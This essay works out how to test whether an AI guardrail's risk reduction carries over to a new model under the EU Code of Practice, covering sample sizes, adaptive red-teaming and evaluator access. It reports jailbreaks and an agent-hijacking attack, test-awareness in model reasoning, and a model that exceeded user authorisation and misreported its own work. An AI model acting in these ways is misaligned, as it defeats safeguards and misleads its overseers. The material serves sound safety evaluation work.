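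The Code's drafters say that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and that developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. According to the notes to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), the Code also has developers run light tests first and more extensive ones if the results warrant them. Salako and colleagues' point that small changes rarely do great damage also supports some leniency.

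The exemption may even encourage developers to make fewer risky changes at once, because they can release a model sooner if they add no new tools and keep their safeguards unchanged.

These arguments are good for small changes, but someone has to decide which changes are small. The engineers who moved guidance software from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5 thought the change was minor. The cost argument is also weaker for AI than for hip implants, because outside experts can attack a new guardrail for a month, while surgeons need years to learn how an implant wears.

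### What the benchmarks miss

The Code's benchmark test can also pass a system that has become less safe. If a developer removed the human approval step from System A, its residual risk would rise from 4% to 16%, but the model's score on a chemistry benchmark would stay the same. Only the test for known differences could catch the change, and only if the developer recognised how much the approval step contributed.

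A rule can also wrongly exclude a new system that resists attacks better than the old one. Gemma 4 resisted attacks much better than Gemma 3 in Mitra's tests, but it is larger and presumably more capable, so it would probably score too high on capability benchmarks to count as "similarly safe or safer". A developer could fix this part of the problem by running both systems, with their safeguards on, against the same new attacks.

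### How small differences add up

Suppose a regulator accepts a new guardrail if its miss rate is at most one percentage point higher than the previous version's. A difference that small is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 10% from one of 11%, a developer would need to test each guardrail on about 15,000 harmful outputs. But if the miss rate starts at 10% and each of ten redesigns adds a full percentage point, it will double to 20%, even though no single comparison showed a serious decline. With a baseline risk of 40%, the residual risk will rise from 4% to 8%.

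It is unclear whether the Code allows a chain like this. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment. According to Appendix 2, the steps that a similar model skips are part of that assessment. On a strict reading, a model that used the exemption has not completed the assessment, so it can't become the next reference. But Appendix 2 doesn't state this outright, and a developer could argue that its model completed every step that applied to it.

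The AI Office could settle the question by requiring developers to compare each new version with the last one that outside experts tested. If the limit were two percentage points above that version's miss rate, the developer in this example would have to bring the experts back for the third redesign.

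## Designing an independent test of the projection

To replace the projected figure with a measured one, System B's developer can freeze the version to be tested, then write down the projection and the rules for judging it. An outside evaluator then chooses attempts the developer has not seen, runs them and publishes the results. Suppose B now has a better-trained model than before, so that without a guardrail only 10% of attempts lead to harm. If A's 90% reduction carries over, B's residual risk will be 1%.

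### Freezing the version and writing the rules

During the test, the developer has to keep everything that could affect the result unchanged: the model, its instructions, the guardrail and its blocking threshold, the tools, and the surrounding code. A bug in that code can let an attack through even if the guardrail works, as Anthropic found with its classifiers. If the developer changes any of these parts, the evaluator has to start again with new attempts.

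The developer and evaluator then agree in writing on what they expect and how they will interpret each possible result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends a similar order in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, where a developer states what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes before gathering evidence. AI companies are weak at this first step. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed twelve companies' safety policies and scored every company below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

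For System B, the document should state the projected figure, the highest acceptable residual risk, the definition of a harmful outcome, the number of tries per attempt, and the mix of attempts. Whether B's residual risk is acceptable and whether the 90% risk reduction carried over should be listed as separate questions.

Each question also needs three possible answers. On residual risk, B passes if the results rule out a rate above the limit and fails if they rule out a rate at or below it. Any other result is inconclusive. The document has to state what happens after an inconclusive result, because a developer with a launch date will be tempted to treat it as a sign that nothing is wrong. If the plan allows extra attempts, it should fix their number in advance. A developer who can keep adding attempts until the result looks good is much more likely to pass by luck.

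### Choosing and running the attempts

The evaluator collects a large pool of attempts, in roughly the proportions that B will face, and draws the test set at random after the freeze. The pool should exclude attempts developed against A. Mitra's attacks on one Gemma generation rarely worked on another, so attacks tuned to A would make B look safer than it is.

If the developer sees the test prompts, it can train the guardrail on them, even by accident. The EU Code of Practice, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, bars developers from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test runs without permission. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test set before the run, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single prompt. Readers can later use it to confirm that the test set stayed the same.

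All the systems should receive the attempts in random order over the same few days, since a hosted model can change from week to week. The people judging the replies should not know which system wrote them. They should read every reply that B gives with its guardrail on, because at this level of risk an AI judge's false alarms could easily outnumber the harmful replies. Spot checks would not reliably find the harmful replies that the AI judge missed. If people read 299 of the unflagged replies and find nothing harmful, up to 1% of the unflagged replies could still be harmful, which would double B's residual risk.

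The evaluator should also record how often the model's reasoning mentions a possible test, and report those cases separately. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend that developers track this frequency during training and set thresholds that block a model from going further.

### Four arms

To find out whether the reduction carried over, the evaluator has to send the same attempts to four versions, or arms: A and B, each with and without its guardrail. This table shows three possible sets of results, as harmful outcomes per 1,000 attempts.

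| Result | A, off | A, on | B, off | B, on | Reduction on A | Reduction on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reduction carries over | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| The reduction does not carry over | 400 | 40 | 100 | 30 | 90% | 70% |
| A's original figure does not repeat | 400 | 120 | 100 | 30 | 70% | 70% |

B has identical results in the last two rows, so a test of B alone could not distinguish them. In the second row, the transfer assumption is false, and the developer needs to find out why the guardrail works less well on B. In the third row, the assumption holds, but the 90% figure was never accurate for A. Perhaps the original attempts were too easy, or the developer had published the best of several results. In that case, the guardrail also works less well on A than the developer reported, and people may still be using A.

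To test the transfer assumption, the evaluator compares the share of harmful outcomes that get past each guardrail. In the second row this share is 10% on A and 30% on B, a ratio of 3. An approximate 95% interval comes from multiplying and dividing the ratio by:

exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d − 4/n))

Here a, b, c and d are the four counts of harmful outcomes, and n is the number of attempts per arm. Because all four arms receive the same attempts, matching the results attempt by attempt can often narrow the interval. For the second row, the interval runs from 1.8 to 5.0, which excludes 1, so the evaluator can reject the transfer assumption.

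The four-arm test can detect a large failure of transfer, but it is poorly suited to showing that two guardrails are equally effective. In the first row, the two reductions match, but the interval still runs from about 0.5 to 2, so B's guardrail could be letting through anywhere from half to twice the share that A's does. Showing that the two shares are within 25% of each other would take about 10,300 attempts per arm.

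The same counts also show that the relative reduction stayed constant between A and B in the first row, while the absolute reduction was 36 percentage points on A and 9 on B.

### How many attempts the residual risk needs

If B causes no harm in 299 independent attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that its residual risk on such attempts is at most 1%. If the risk were exactly 1%, the probability of no harm in 299 attempts would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

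Good systems often don't pass under this rule. If the projection is exactly right and B's rate is 1%, B has a 5% chance of passing. Even a system with a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the maximum allowed, passes only about 74% of the time. A larger test can allow a few harmful outcomes and still support the same claim. The table gives the chance of passing under three rules.

| B's true residual risk | 299 attempts, none harmful (limit 1%) | 1,000 attempts, up to 4 harmful (limit 1%) | 1,000 attempts, up to 12 harmful (limit 2%) |
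|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% | 79% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 4% |

More attempts do not help settle the result for a system whose true rate of harmful outcomes is exactly at the limit. With 1,000 attempts and a 1% limit, B passes with 4 or fewer harmful outcomes and fails with 16 or more, and anything in between is inconclusive. If B's true rate is exactly 1%, the result will be inconclusive about 92% of the time.

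A developer who projects 1% and can accept no more than 1% should expect B to fail the test, even if the projection is exactly right. If 2% is acceptable, a system at 1% has a 79% chance of passing with 1,000 attempts, and about a 98% chance with 2,000 attempts and up to 29 harmful outcomes allowed. If 2% is not acceptable, B has to be considerably better than projected to pass, which the developer can work out before paying for any test.

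The evaluator also needs a rule for the relative reduction. If harm follows 100 of 1,000 attempts without the guardrail and 10 of 1,000 with it, the measured reduction is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 81% to 95%. The evaluator might sensibly pass B's guardrail if the whole interval lies above 80% and fail it if the whole interval lies below 80%. The 90% reduction would narrowly pass. A fall from 100 to 30, which is a 70% reduction with an interval from 55% to just under 80%, would fail.

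A guardrail that truly reduces risk by 90% has just over a 50% chance of passing this rule with 1,000 attempts per arm and about a 95% chance with 3,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of harmful outcomes with the guardrail on, so extra attempts help most in that arm. Using 4,000 attempts with the guardrail on and 1,000 with it off would narrow the interval around a measured 90% reduction to 86%–93%.

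### Variants of one attack

All these numbers depend on the attempts being independent, but red-teamers often reword one promising attack many times. The guardrail will probably block most of the variants if it recognises the underlying trick, and let most of them through if it doesn't. The tenth variant therefore adds much less information than a new attack would.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with a standard formula:

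effective number of attempts = number of attempts ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of variants of each attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose an evaluator runs 10 variants each of 30 attacks, for 300 attempts in total. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones. If none causes harm, the evaluator can claim that the residual risk is at most about 5.3%, whereas 300 independent attempts would support a bound of 1%. If all the variants of an attack succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts are equivalent to 30 independent ones, and the bound is 9.5%.

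An evaluator who wants the 1% bound therefore needs 299 different attacks, ideally from many people, since one person's attacks tend to share ideas. The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack in the pool. If the pool contains only English text, passing the test provides no bound for attacks that use images.

Adjusting the guardrail and retesting after each failure resembles publishing only the best of several results. If five successive versions all have a true harm rate of 1%, there is a 22% chance that at least one completes 299 attempts without harm. Each new version needs new attempts, and the published report should list every run, including the failures.

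### Testers who adapt to B

A random set of attempts cannot measure how well B withstands someone who studies it and looks for its weak points. Testing that requires a separate phase in which skilled testers attack B for a fixed time, see what it blocks and adapt. Samwald and colleagues' Code requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. That now means giving the testers capable AI agents. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts.

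OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team found two security flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A fixed list of prompts would probably have missed this attack, because finding it depended on learning how the product's layers fitted together and adapting to them.

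This phase measures the effort needed to reach the first serious failure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used a similar measure for years. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's red-teamers took to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still got around the safeguards of every system they tested, so a pass-or-fail record would not have shown the improvement.

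Suppose 12 testers each spend up to 40 hours on B, and three of them break it, after 9, 22 and 31 hours. Including the 360 hours spent by the nine who failed, the testers spent 422 hours, or about 141 hours per success. Averaging only the three successful times would give about 21 hours, which ignores the failed attempts. The evaluator should also report the individual times, because a real attacker who breaks B after 9 hours can share the method with others.

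Averaging this phase into the residual risk could make B look safer after a successful attack. If B caused harm in 10 of 1,000 random attempts, and a tester then needed 20,000 queries to cause harm once, the combined rate would be 11 in 21,000, or about 0.05%. That is about a twentieth of the 1% rate from the random attempts alone.

The developer has to decide in advance how much effort is enough, and this depends on the harm. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes one method, in which the evaluator estimates how much effort an attacker needs to get past each safeguard, then uses a model of how many attackers would give up to estimate the harm that remains. The second step is much less certain than the first, since nobody can run an experiment on people who want to build weapons. But the method gives the developer a reason for choosing 100 hours as the threshold instead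 of 10.

If the testers also attack A, half of them should start with A and half with B. Otherwise, whatever they learn from the first system will make the second one look weaker.

### Harmless requests

The evaluator also has to measure how much legitimate use B prevents, because a guardrail that blocks everything cuts harm by 100%. Samwald and colleagues' Code likewise encourages safeguards in biology that reduce the danger without unduly limiting useful biomedical work.

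The test needs ordinary requests and requests that only look dangerous, such as a pharmacist's question about lethal doses. The evaluator should report the two groups separately and run both with the guardrail on and off, since B's model will refuse some harmless requests even without the guardrail. The arithmetic is the same as for harm. If the developer can accept wrongly blocking 2% of ordinary requests, B passes when it wrongly blocks no more than 12 of 1,000 in the test.

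The guardrail must have the same blocking threshold in the harm test and the false-alarm test. Otherwise a developer could measure harm at a strict setting and false alarms at a lenient one, and publish two good figures that no single version of B can achieve together.

For agents, the evaluator should also count unfinished tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within what users had authorised. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems describes a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and keeping it from giving up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models. A developer who measured only one of these behaviours could mistake an improvement made at the expense of the other for overall progress.

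### Independence and access

The EU Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It doesn't specify whether a fee creates financial dependence. A developer could reduce any such dependence by paying a fixed fee in advance and using evaluators who have plenty of other clients.

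Evaluators need expertise in the relevant harm and in model testing. Under the Code, they also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The four-arm test requires this access because evaluators cannot measure a baseline while the guardrail is running. Developers can provide it, as shown by AISI's tests of the two GPT-6 Astra models, which used versions without the public models' guardrails against cyberattacks.

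The 20 business days that the Code recommends seem workable for a chatbot. The automated runs take a few days, and twelve testers can each finish 40 hours of attacks in a week. At five minutes per reply, one person can judge 1,000 replies in about 83 hours.

Besides the exemption for models similar to an older one, a developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer relying on a projection would have to add that uncertainty to the uncertainty about how well the risk reduction transfers.

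### Arrangements in late 2026

AISI has more experience testing safeguards than almost any other public body, but it depends on developers' permission. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes two setbacks in September 2026. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with AISI until US authorities had tested them.

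OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company has introduced safety cases and accepts that its new requirements slow releases. Two months earlier, the company had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns about "paper safety", in which a safety case only rubber-stamps a decision. A developer can partly guard against this by writing down, before the test, what result would count as a failure.

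OpenAI also signed agreements in November with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organisations can receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo's assignment comes closest to a test of safeguards because it covers whether OpenAI's existing ones would detect a model secretly working against its developers.

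Critics say the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen. An evaluator can run a four-arm test without reading internal messages. But employees could say how many guardrails the developer had tried before choosing this one, which the evaluator cannot learn by testing the finished system.

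Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

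Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord neither sets up a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. One auditor might therefore measure a safeguard with and without the component, while another accepts the developer's projection.

A shared method may come from industry or legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. OpenAI also supports two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

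### Cost, delay and secrecy

Most of the cost of testing a chatbot is people's time, but agents are more expensive to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's network took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $50,000, and a full four-arm test with 1,000 runs per arm would cost about $670,000. A developer of long-running agents may have to run fewer or shorter tasks and make a weaker claim. The evaluator can save some money by stopping early if B fails. With 1,000 attempts and a 1% limit, for example, the evaluator can stop at the sixteenth harmful outcome because the remaining attempts can't change the result.

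Delay is a more serious objection to testing when the new system is safer. Suppose A faces 100,000 attempts a month with a residual risk of 4%, and B's projected 1% is correct. Waiting a month for the test allows 3,000 harmful outcomes that B would have prevented. But if B's true rate is 7%, releasing it untested adds 3,000 harmful outcomes a month until someone notices. A developer could reduce the harm from waiting by running the test alongside other launch preparations, or by first giving B to a small group of users in a setting where failures do little damage.

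The test results for GPT-6.1 Astra show why checking a new version is worth some delay. According to the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests and was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done. Anyone who had relied on GPT-6 Astra's record would have expected better. OpenAI ran these tests itself, so a developer doesn't always need an outside tester to find poor results, though one matters more when the developer has a reason to overlook them.

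A full list of successful attacks would help attackers, so the evaluator can keep the prompts private and publish the rules, the number of attempts and harmful outcomes of each type, and the intervals. AISI likewise accepts that developers needn't share every detail with everyone, and sees value in publishing redacted versions of their justifications.

The harder problem is preventing a developer from using confidentiality to hide a bad result. Apollo's terms with OpenAI address this. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A contract for testing B could go further by guaranteeing that the evaluator may always publish the counts and whether B passed.

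### Changes that require a new test

The EU Code requires a developer to reassess a model after a serious incident, if people start using it in materially different ways, or if its abilities change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds events outside the developer's control, such as the discovery of a new way around safeguards.

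For System B, the evaluator doesn't have to repeat everything each time.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or new safety architecture | All four arms, the harmless requests and the adaptive phase |
| Retrained guardrail or new blocking threshold | B with the guardrail on, the harmless requests and the adaptive phase |
| New tool, language or file type | Both B arms and the harmless requests, using the new type, and the adaptive phase |
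| Customers can now train the model further | Both B arms and the adaptive phase, on versions that testers have trained to be less cautious |
| New attack method becomes public | The adaptive phase, and B with the guardrail on if many attackers start using the method |
| Serious incident | Attempts similar to the one that succeeded, then any part of the test that should have caught it |

Rewarding anyone who reports a new jailbreak can provide a warning between tests, and AISI suggests this as one source of continuous evidence about risk.

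The developer should also keep the frozen version of B runnable, because B will be the source system when the next architecture arrives. The evaluator will then need to run B again, with and without its guardrail, on attempts that neither system has faced.
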